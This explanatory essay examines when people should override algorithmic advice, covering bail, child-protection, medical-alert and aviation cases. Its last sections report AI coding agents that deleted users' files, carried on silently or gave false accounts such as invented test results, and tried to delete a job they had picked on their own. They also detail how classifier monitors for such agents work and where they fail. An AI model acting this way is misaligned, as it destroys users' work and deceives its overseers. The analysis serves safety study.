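Angelova and colleagues tested whether private information explained the difference by training a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts that the software also used. Each model approximates what the judges would have done if they had applied their usual habits consistently to those facts. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the software. The better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Something outside the software's data therefore seems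 to have helped the better judges and misled the weaker ones.

Some of the misleading information was in the written reports. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge was a better predictor. At the same level of risk, they also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. The better judges more often released people on conditions such as treatment for drug or alcohol problems. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

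The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to alarming news. Occasionally someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, such as murder or kidnapping. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The arrest provided almost no information about the risk posed by the next defendant, and the judge who heard about it usually hadn't released the person arrested.

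These comparisons are only suggestive, because nobody randomly assigned judges to use one kind of information or another. The better group includes any judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the software was below 90%, so some of its members probably did worse. As a group, though, these judges had a misconduct rate about 1.5 percentage points below the software's.

### Advice that people could ignore

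Social workers and college advisers have to both predict what will happen to someone and decide how to help them, so they may have good reasons to depart from a risk score even when it is accurate.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) describe a trial in a large Colorado county involving 4,681 children whom callers had reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of being taken into foster care within two years. The workers did not have to consult or follow the score.

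Access to the score reduced an index of possible harm, based on hospital records, by 0.05 standard deviations. It also cut hospital visits for injuries by 21%, though that result was only borderline significant on its own. The teams investigated about 30% of families with or without the score, but chose them better with it. When a team had the score, the children it decided not to investigate came to less harm, and investigators were more likely to find injuries among the children they visited.

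The workers achieved this without following the score. With or without the tool, they were about as likely to investigate children with low scores as children with high ones. They had grounds to depart from the score, because it was based mainly on the family's history and took no account of the new allegation. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could have a low score, yet state law required an investigation. In other cases, a high score reflected old problems that the agency had recently investigated.

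The trial randomized who saw the score, not which decisions departed from it, so it does not directly measure the effect of overriding. The closest evidence comes from children who scored 20, the highest possible score, but whom workers decided not to investigate. These children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when it could. So when workers knew a child had the highest score and still decided against an investigation, the child on average came to little more harm than others.

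Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, which left them more time to consider what had changed. The evidence from the teams' notes is modest but fits this account. Teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention family structure, and more likely by a similar amount to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". Almost all the reduction in harm came in complex cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

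The law did not allow the researchers to test letting the score alone decide, so they simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Workers had investigated some children whom this policy would have skipped, and the researchers assumed, in the software's favour, that those children would have been no worse off without a visit. Even so, workers with the tool appeared to do slightly better under realistic assumptions, though the difference was not statistically significant. The test was fairly easy for the workers because they had heard the new allegation, which the software lacked. The result is a good reason to keep people involved when the software lacks such an important fact, but it doesn't show that they would still improve decisions if the software had it.

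College advisers learn this kind of fact from conversation. Georgia State University tested a programme that combined early warnings from software with intensive advising, and gave each adviser about 150 students. Students in the programme had better grades and were more likely to graduate than those in a control group. The trial measured the effect of the programme as a whole, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the advisers' judgment.

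Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for advisers' judgment in their records of 3,507 meetings with 424 students. They paired students whose administrative records were nearly identical, then repeatedly swapped the advisers' actions between the members of a pair at random. If an action predicted students' results better in the real data than in the shuffled data, the administrative records could not fully explain the connection. Five of the 20 kinds of action passed this test, and they made up about two-thirds of all actions (5,615 of 8,385).

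The data do not establish that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were expert. Suppose an adviser draws up degree plans with 50 of 100 students who have identical records. Forty of those 50 get high grades, compared with 25 of the other 50. She may have noticed which students would benefit from a plan, or she may have made plans with the keenest students, who would have done well anyway. Both explanations fit the numbers, and Schechtman and colleagues prove that no amount of such data can distinguish between them without further assumptions.

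The advisers' notes give some evidence that they knew things the university's software didn't. One adviser arranged a student's classes close together because a health condition made walking difficult, and the software would have had trouble inferring that from grades and test scores. But other notes suggest that some students would have returned anyway. Advisers often recommended a schedule because the student had asked for one, and a student who asks about next term's classes probably intends to come back. The researchers also had no record of what the software had predicted for each student, so they could not tell which actions went against it. The study is therefore better evidence that advisers use private information than that their overrides help.

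### Disparities between groups

In the bail study, judges whose overrides made decisions more accurate than the software's were also more likely to make them fairer. The researchers measured fairness by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the software would have produced, though they did not eliminate it.

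In the child protection trial, Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families all had higher average harm than other children without the tool, although the difference for Black children was imprecise. Access to the score appeared to reduce these gaps by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a problem with a command in their statistical software.

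Access to the score seemed to reduce unnecessary investigations of Black families. In the control group, workers investigated Black children with below-average risk scores far more often than other children with similar scores. When workers could see the scores, the two rates were about the same. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

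Letting the score decide alone might have created different disparities. In the simulation, it led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers carried out on their own, without further reducing harm to those children. Workers' freedom to depart from the score may have protected these families from unnecessary investigations. However, the simulation assumed that cases would be investigated strictly in order of score, which the tool's designers never intended.

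In the advising study, Schechtman and colleagues did not measure whether the advisers' discretion widened or narrowed gaps between groups of students. Georgia State leaves race and ethnicity out of its warning systems.

### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

Private information is the most common explanation for good overrides, and several of these studies support it indirectly. The better bail judges gained from something outside the software's data, and the car parts merchants did best where the tool probably had the least information. But no experiment compared the results of overrides by operators who were given an extra fact with those by operators who weren't. The bail study also shows that having more information is not enough. Both groups of judges received the same kind of report, and the weaker group would have done better to ignore the information in it that the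 software didn't use.

The evidence for selectivity is stronger. Zalando blocked overrides at random and found that the effect on profit depended on where the blocked overrides fell in a ranking it had made beforehand. Selectivity here means choosing the right cases to override, which is different from overriding rarely. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often hired worse employees. But in Angelova and colleagues' own study, better and weaker judges overrode at similar rates, so an employer who sets a low target for overrides may lose good ones as well as bad ones.

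Nobody has yet shown how well a filter like Zalando's would work once operators knew about it. Some managers might stop proposing weak discounts. Others might learn which discounts the forecasts favor and propose only those, so the company would lose overrides based on facts missing from the forecasts. Zalando could check for this by letting through a small random sample of the overrides its filter would block.

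The case that feedback would improve overrides is mostly inference. A judge may hear that a defendant she released committed a crime, but she can't find out whether one she detained would have stayed out of trouble, so she has little chance to learn that she detains too many of the wrong people. Consistent with this, more experienced judges were not significantly better, and judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. Neither finding shows that better feedback would have helped. A retailer could test that by blocking a few overrides at random, telling some managers how products sold with and without their overrides, and checking whether those managers' later overrides improved.

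Incentives affect how often people override. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. This is consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For instance, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the software's recommendation can point to it in her defence.

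Incentives that reduce overrides may not improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. Public pressure made the judges override less, but the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little.

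## What happens when safety warnings are overridden or bypassed

Most research on overridden safety warnings is about the warnings doctors see when they prescribe a drug that may interact dangerously with another one the patient takes. The results of these overrides are easier to observe than those of a judge's decision to detain someone, because the patient often receives the drug and the medical record may show whether it did any harm.

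*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-drug interaction alerts and estimated that prescribers override 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint, and no journal version seems to have appeared.

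How alarming an 80% override rate is depends on how many of the warnings were right. Medical researchers call an override "inappropriate" when the warning should have been followed, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the inappropriate share of overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies they reviewed examined what happened to patients.

### When ignoring a warning is right

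Doctors who override a warning often know something the software missed. In intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, software warned that patients were about to receive two blood thinners when the doctor was stopping one and starting the other. Doctors also overrode 99 warnings that a patient was allergic to acetaminophen, a common painkiller. The patient's record listed an allergy to acetaminophen alone in only ten of these cases. The other records listed a reaction to a combination of drugs, such as acetaminophen with oxycodone, and the other ingredient may have caused it.

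Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* The hospitals had already removed many of the less useful interaction warnings, but prescribers still overrode about 60% of the 24,849 that appeared over three years. The researchers randomly picked eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 338 of these 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The share might be higher among prescribers who override less often.

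An appropriate override can still lead to poor care. Prescribers had to give a reason for each override, and the most common was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. They gave this reason for 121 of the appropriate overrides, but their records showed monitoring in only 43 of those cases (35.5%). Across all types of promised action, they followed through on 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. So only 43% of all 496 overrides were both appropriate and followed by the promised action.

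Asking operators for their reasons may do little to improve overrides, because they may pick a reason from the menu just to get past the screen. When a prescriber selects "will monitor", software could order the relevant blood test automatically so that the monitoring is less likely to be forgotten.

In 45 of the 158 inappropriate overrides, the drug combination could have caused a sharp fall in blood pressure, as sildenafil (Viagra) can when a patient also takes nitroglycerin for chest pain. Another 34 put patients at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to drugs that raise serotonin levels.

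### Why the inappropriate share varies so much

Some kinds of warning are much more accurate than others. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that 63.4% to 100% of allergy warning overrides were appropriate, compared with 14.3% to 57% for warnings about older patients and 0% to 95% for interaction warnings. The studies covered different warnings and used different criteria, and some accepted "will monitor" as a good reason for an override. Careless judging probably doesn't explain the spread, because judges within each study agreed closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97).

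The Brigham intensive care study, which Poly and colleagues include, shows how misleading an override rate can be. The rates in the middle column are based on all warnings of each type, and those in the last column are based on a selection of the overrides.

| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% |
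| Allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Doctors overrode warnings about dose and kidney function equally often, but more than half of the dose overrides were inappropriate, compared with only about one in eight of the kidney overrides. The warnings about older patients were probably the most successful of the five types, since doctors heeded nearly all of them. Their figure in the last column is the worst, but it is based on only 21 overrides, 18 of which were inappropriate.

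A hospital can raise the share of overrides that are inappropriate by removing wrong warnings from its software. Suppose a system gives 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are right, and doctors override all 900 wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. The override rate is 92%, and 2% of the overrides are inappropriate. The hospital then removes 850 of the wrong warnings, and doctors treat the remaining 150 as they did before. They now override 70, or 47%, and 29% of those overrides are inappropriate. Doctors wrongly ignored 20 warnings in both cases, so patients are no worse off. The number of right warnings that doctors ignore is a better guide to safety than either percentage, but somebody has to review patients' records to count them.

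### What the wrong overrides cost

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital studied 2,448 overridden warnings in six intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists agreed that 81.6% of the overrides were appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' judgments, then decided whether the drug had harmed the patient. There were 16.5 potential and definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override (95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71).

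One patient's heart stopped after a doctor overrode a warning about adding trazodone, an antidepressant and sedative, to the HIV drug ritonavir. The patient died a few days later. An abnormal heart rhythm had already been recorded on admission, and the patient was also receiving a third drug, for agitation. The reviewers considered it possible, but not certain, that the drugs were responsible.

The study compared two kinds of override and had no comparison group in which doctors heeded the warning, so it can't show that heeding every warning would cut harm to a sixth. Its measure of harm also overlapped with its measure of appropriateness. Most of the interaction warnings were about drugs that lengthen the QTc interval, the time the heart takes to recover electrically between beats. The researchers counted any QTc above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event, and they used the patient's earlier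 QTc to help decide whether an override was appropriate. A patient who started at 490 would be more likely to be in the inappropriate group, and also more likely to pass 500 whatever the doctor prescribed. QTc lengthening accounted for at least 36 of the 56 adverse events. Reviewers classified only four of the 56 as definite.

Heeding warnings has a cost too. If doctors had cancelled every prescription in the sample, they would have given up about 1,998 sensible ones to avoid 450 poor ones. Let H be the average harm from a poor prescription and D the average harm from giving up a sensible one. Cancelling them all helps only if

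450·H > 1,998·D

so H would have to be more than 4.4 times D. That may be true where a good substitute exists, because D is then small. It is much less likely for a patient who needs a particular antibiotic tonight.

Better judgment about which warnings to heed might also prevent less harm than the odds ratio suggests. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides. If the published rates refer to these cases, about 13 of the 56 events followed inappropriate overrides and about 43 followed appropriate ones. Each appropriate override was much less likely to be followed by an event, but there were many more of them.

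Other studies also suggest that overrides rarely lead to harm. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on the US government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes a review of more than 47,000 overridden warnings in intensive care. Most of the overrides were appropriate, and the reviewers identified seven adverse events, which were more likely when the override was a mistake. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no adverse events in 43 cases where doctors overrode a warning about drugs that should not be combined. With only 43 cases, the true rate could be as high as 7%, by the same 3/n rule that applied to the clerk's clean checks.

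### Redesigning the warnings

Hospitals can make warnings more accurate, but changing software can undo that work. Brigham and Women's spent years tuning its own system before moving to a commercial one in 2015. In the intensive care units, warnings rose about fivefold. Wong and colleagues found that overrides were also much more frequent under the commercial system. For example, the new system warned about potassium and magnesium in patients with kidney trouble, which the old one had not done, and most of these warnings were clinically unimportant.

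Tiering matches the strength of a warning to the danger. In the primary care system that Slight and colleagues studied, a warning about a life-threatening interaction blocked the prescription until the doctor stopped one of the drugs. A warning about a serious interaction required the doctor to cancel or give a reason, and one about a minor interaction appeared on the screen without interrupting. Hospitals can also send some warnings to pharmacists, who know more about drugs and whose job includes checking prescriptions. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, a systematic review, suggests that both approaches may reduce fatigue. But pharmacists usually know less than the doctor about the patient, and sending them every doubtful warning may only shift the fatigue to them.

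Patient-specific filtering is meant to reduce false warnings. Malone (2023), who led a US government-funded project on the subject, argues that software should use facts about the patient and the drugs to decide which interactions matter. In one project that used this approach, researchers made nearly a third of the interaction warnings depend more on context and removed another sixth, and the override rate fell from 93.9% to 46.8%. Another project showed warnings about drugs that raise potassium only for patients whose recent potassium level was already fairly high. This removed 92.8% of the interruptions without a statistically significant change in how many patients developed excess potassium.

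A lower override rate doesn't prove that doctors prescribe more safely, as the example of the 1,000 warnings shows. A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units measured prescribing directly. The units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about drug interactions that matter in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the rate at which staff gave high-risk drug combinations fell by 12% after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). However, four of the units had no interaction warnings before the trial, so the result combines the effects of removing poor warnings and introducing good ones.

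It is much less certain that any of this makes patients healthier. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight studies that compared care with and without interaction warnings well enough to include, covering 43,413 patients. Warnings changed prescribing modestly, with an odds ratio of 2.08 that only just reached significance. They did not significantly reduce harmful interactions (odds ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34), and the interval is wide enough that they could have prevented many or none. Deaths were rare in both groups, at 0.14% with the warnings and 0.07% without, and the difference could have been due to chance.

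*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies of all kinds of prescribing warning, is more encouraging, as 58 of the studies found that prescribing improved. Where the effects of different warnings could be separated, allergy warnings helped in all four studies, warnings based on laboratory results in nine of 11, and interaction warnings in only five of ten. Studies with weaker designs were more likely to find a benefit, with 50 of 56 before-and-after or time series studies doing so, compared with eight of 13 randomised trials. Only about a sixth of the 69 studies measured patients' health, and seven of those found an improvement.

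The two reviews are fairly easy to reconcile. Interaction warnings are among the least effective kinds, and a change in what doctors prescribe does not always change what happens to patients. One health system identified patients at high risk of a drug-induced heart rhythm problem and warned their doctors, but the problem remained about as common as before.

Making a warning almost impossible to override can harm patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes a randomised trial of a near-total block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. The block reduced how often doctors prescribed the two together, but it also delayed the antibiotic for patients who needed it and led some doctors to stop warfarin by accident, and the researchers ended the trial early. Doctors need a quick way to override such a block when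 they know a patient needs both drugs.

### Going around the pharmacist

Many hospitals keep drugs in automated dispensing cabinets on the wards. A nurse normally takes out only what a doctor has ordered and a pharmacist has approved, but in an emergency the nurse can use the cabinet's override function to take a drug without waiting for the pharmacist. Hospitals call this an override, but it works as a bypass because the pharmacist never examines that withdrawal.

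Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, reviewed 54 papers on these cabinets. Many reported fewer medication errors, and in one British mental health hospital the cabinets cut the average time to give a dose from 2.94 minutes to 2.37. But the review also includes a warning that frequent overrides outside emergencies contribute to errors. Overriding easily becomes a habit because it saves a few minutes each time and the drug is nearly always the right one. At one hospital that inspectors visited in 2019, staff called the number of overrides "voluminous" and said this had gone on for years. The hospital's policy required regular audits of overrides, but staff said nobody was tracking them.

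In December 2017 an override at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville led to a patient's death. The fullest official account is the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, which had the hospital inspected. The patient had bleeding in the brain but was awake and alert. She was due for a scan on 26 December and asked for something to calm her because she was claustrophobic. A doctor ordered Versed, a sedative, and a pharmacist approved the order at 2:49 p.m.

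A nurse helping out on the unit went to the cabinet. She told inspectors she could not find Versed under the patient's name, although the records show it was available there. She switched to the override function, typed "VE" and chose the first drug on the list. The cabinet was searching by generic name, and Versed is a brand name for midazolam. At 2:59 she took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

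Several other things could have stopped her. A message warned her that the drug was not on the patient's list, and a red box stated that overrides were for urgent orders. As hospital staff described them, these warnings were about using the override, not the danger of vecuronium, so a nurse who overrode often would have learned to expect them. The drug was a powder that she had to mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes ready to use. She was talking to a trainee at the time, and she read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial without checking the name again. The radiology department did not yet have the barcode scanners that might have caught the mismatch.

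Nobody monitored the patient afterwards. Radiology nurses had declined to give the sedative because they thought she would need monitoring, but the patient's regular nurse said she would not. Technicians could see her on a camera, but the picture was too poor to show whether she was breathing. A passing porter noticed she was unresponsive, and staff called for emergency help at 3:29. She died early the next morning.

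CMS also found failures by the hospital. The hospital listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but had no guidance on how to monitor patients given such drugs, and it did not report the death to the state health department as the law required. By the time inspectors visited, almost a year after the death, it had removed vecuronium from the drugs that nurses could take by override, but rocuronium, a similar paralysing drug, was still available that way. A pharmacist explained that staff needed it immediately in emergencies. That is a fair reason to keep the override, but not to let staff select the drug by typing only two letters. A third letter would have distinguished "VER" from "VEC" in the nurse's search.

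Vanderbilt submitted a plan that included new monitoring rules, staff training and weekly checks of patients' records, but said this was not an admission of fault. Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018) reports that the agency accepted the plan on 29 November 2018.

Prosecutors charged the nurse with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient safety organisation, opposed the prosecution and called for a response aimed at the system instead. ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* argues that the same error could happen anywhere, because hospitals often have the same weaknesses in how they use dispensing cabinets. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.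 Elish's moral crumple zone fits the case only partly, since the nurse missed several chances to notice the mistake. But punishing her would not have stopped another nurse from typing "VE" into a cabinet and making the same error.

### Letting an agent run without asking

Users of AI agents can also bypass a check by turning off approval prompts. Users had done this in 80 of the 290 reports of file misuse that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses. One user of Cursor, a programming tool, switched off its protection against deleting files so that an agent could remove some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

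Among the reports where the outcome was known, 40% of users could not fully recover what they had lost, and 29% could recover it only with substantial effort. About 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks did harm outside the project the agent was working on, for instance to system files or personal documents. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as inventing test results, in another 11%. A user who has turned off the prompts and relies on the agent's summary may therefore get no warning.

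These numbers don't measure how much danger automatic approval adds, because the reports cover only sessions that went wrong. Automatic approval played a part in about 28% of the reports, but it is also common in ordinary use, as Anthropic's figure of 25% for interactive Claude Code sessions suggests. If bypassing made no difference to the risk, about a quarter of the reports would involve it anyway. The similar figures don't show that bypassing is harmless either, because they come from different products and periods, and people who bypass the checks may be more skilled or keep better backups.

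Leaving the prompts on would not have prevented all the damage. Faults in the software around the model, such as filters that an agent could bypass with a different command, contributed to 218 of the reports. Some users also turned off a sandbox because it kept blocking ordinary work.

The researchers built an alternative called YoloFS, which holds an agent's file changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. The user can see which files changed instead of working out what a command would do. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the damage themselves. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and users had fewer requests to answer. The system still asks before an agent opens sensitive files, because rejecting changes cannot undo an agent's reading of a password.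 The tests did not measure whether real users would spot bad changes in the final review, and a long list of changed files could become another batch that people accept without reading.

### Überlingen and the 737 MAX

Two cases from aviation show why no simple rule about obeying or overriding automation is always safe. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which detects other aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend. The system instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

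The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction instead of the system's, while the Boeing's crew followed the system. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, one of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died, according to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

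TCAS coordinates its advice between aircraft, so that one climbs while the other descends. If only one crew complies, the advice can make matters worse by moving that crew's aircraft into the other's path. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised either crew, and the Boeing's crew did not tell him they were descending until 13 seconds before the collision. In this case, the automation had information that the controller, whose instruction the Tupolev's crew trusted, did not have.

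The crew's choice was more reasonable than it looks. BFU found that the international rules on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently. The Swiss air traffic company had also for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

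Obeying the automation on the Boeing 737 MAX would have been fatal when a sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a false reading shortly after take-off from Jakarta, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

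The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that MCAS used to push the nose down, and landed safely. Indonesia's accident investigators found that this crew's written report left out important details, so the next crew did not learn what had worked. The investigators also found that a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS and that the pilots' manuals did not describe it. The US National Transportation Safety Board added that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly to such a fault, without testing how they would cope with the other alarms a failed sensor sets off.

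Knowing how to switch the system off was not always enough. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and the crew cut power to the motor. They then had to turn a wheel by hand to raise the nose, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the wheel. They appear to have turned the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

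A rule to trust the automation would probably have saved the people over Überlingen, but a rule to trust the pilots' judgment would have been better on the 737 MAX, provided they had a workable way to act on it. This is largely because the two systems had different information. TCAS had current information from both aircraft, which the controller lacked. MCAS relied on one sensor, while the pilots had a second set of instruments to compare it with. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and pilots can always overpower it.

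Pilots need such rules in advance because they may have no time to work out which source is right. The Tupolev's crew had about 36 seconds between the first instruction to climb and the collision. A doctor who sees a drug warning usually has longer and can check the patient's last blood test before deciding.

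## Whether software can take over routine approval

Users of Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming agents can now have a second piece of software answer most approval prompts instead of turning the prompts off. In Anthropic's trial, this kind of check stopped far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, but the danger was clear. Other tests have measured how often it blocks harmless work and what it misses when the danger is less obvious.

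### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow many actions. The agent may read and search files, which changes nothing, and edit files inside the project, because programmers can normally restore earlier versions. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action.

The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding. The classifier applies more than 20 rules about dangerous behaviour, such as deleting shared data or disabling logs, and compares the action with what the user asked for. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident, a user asked an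 agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this because the job could have been someone else's.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier actions, which might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up.

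When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running in a script with nobody to ask, it stops.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it needs to go beyond those limits, a second Codex agent decides whether it may. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The second agent approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The first agent found a safer way in four of those seven cases, so the user had three questions to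 answer instead of 720.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a software reviewer that can see the results of earlier actions and occasionally looks up information itself. A user who disagrees with a rejection can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer may still refuse some kinds of action.

### The error rates from March

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for auto mode, based on its own employees' use of Claude Code. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about 40. It also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

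The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 850 of the ordinary ones. Adding the second stage raises sensitivity (d′) from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the full system is better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. It also raises the criterion from about −0.1 to 0.8, which means the system requires more evidence before it blocks an action. The suspicious and lenient clerks both had a sensitivity of 2, though their invoices may be harder or easier to judge than an agent's commands.

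The sample has only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these actions because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later. Overreach that nobody noticed is missing from the sample, and it may also be harder for software to detect.

A false block rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions, auto mode would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. Roughly five in six blocks would be wrong, as with the flagged invoices. But these false alarms are much less disruptive, because they go to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task.

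In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of code changes awaiting review), and the agent tries to force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier identifies the danger but treats the general instruction as permission. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved a similar action before. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

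Only the user knows what they meant, and rereading the instruction more carefully may not reveal it. If a manager tells the clerk to "sort out" a supplier's account, the clerk can ask whether that includes paying a disputed $50,000 invoice. Software can ask too, but each question brings back an interruption that auto mode is supposed to remove.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also tried to measure whether people who use auto mode suffer less harm. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent had done, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for that harm. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live company database.

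According to Anthropic, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained harm of severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison was not randomised. Auto mode was not yet the default, so users or their employers had chosen it, possibly for safer work. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for "sensitive work" and unfamiliar code. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more chances to damage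 a live database, even if manual approval works just as well as auto mode.

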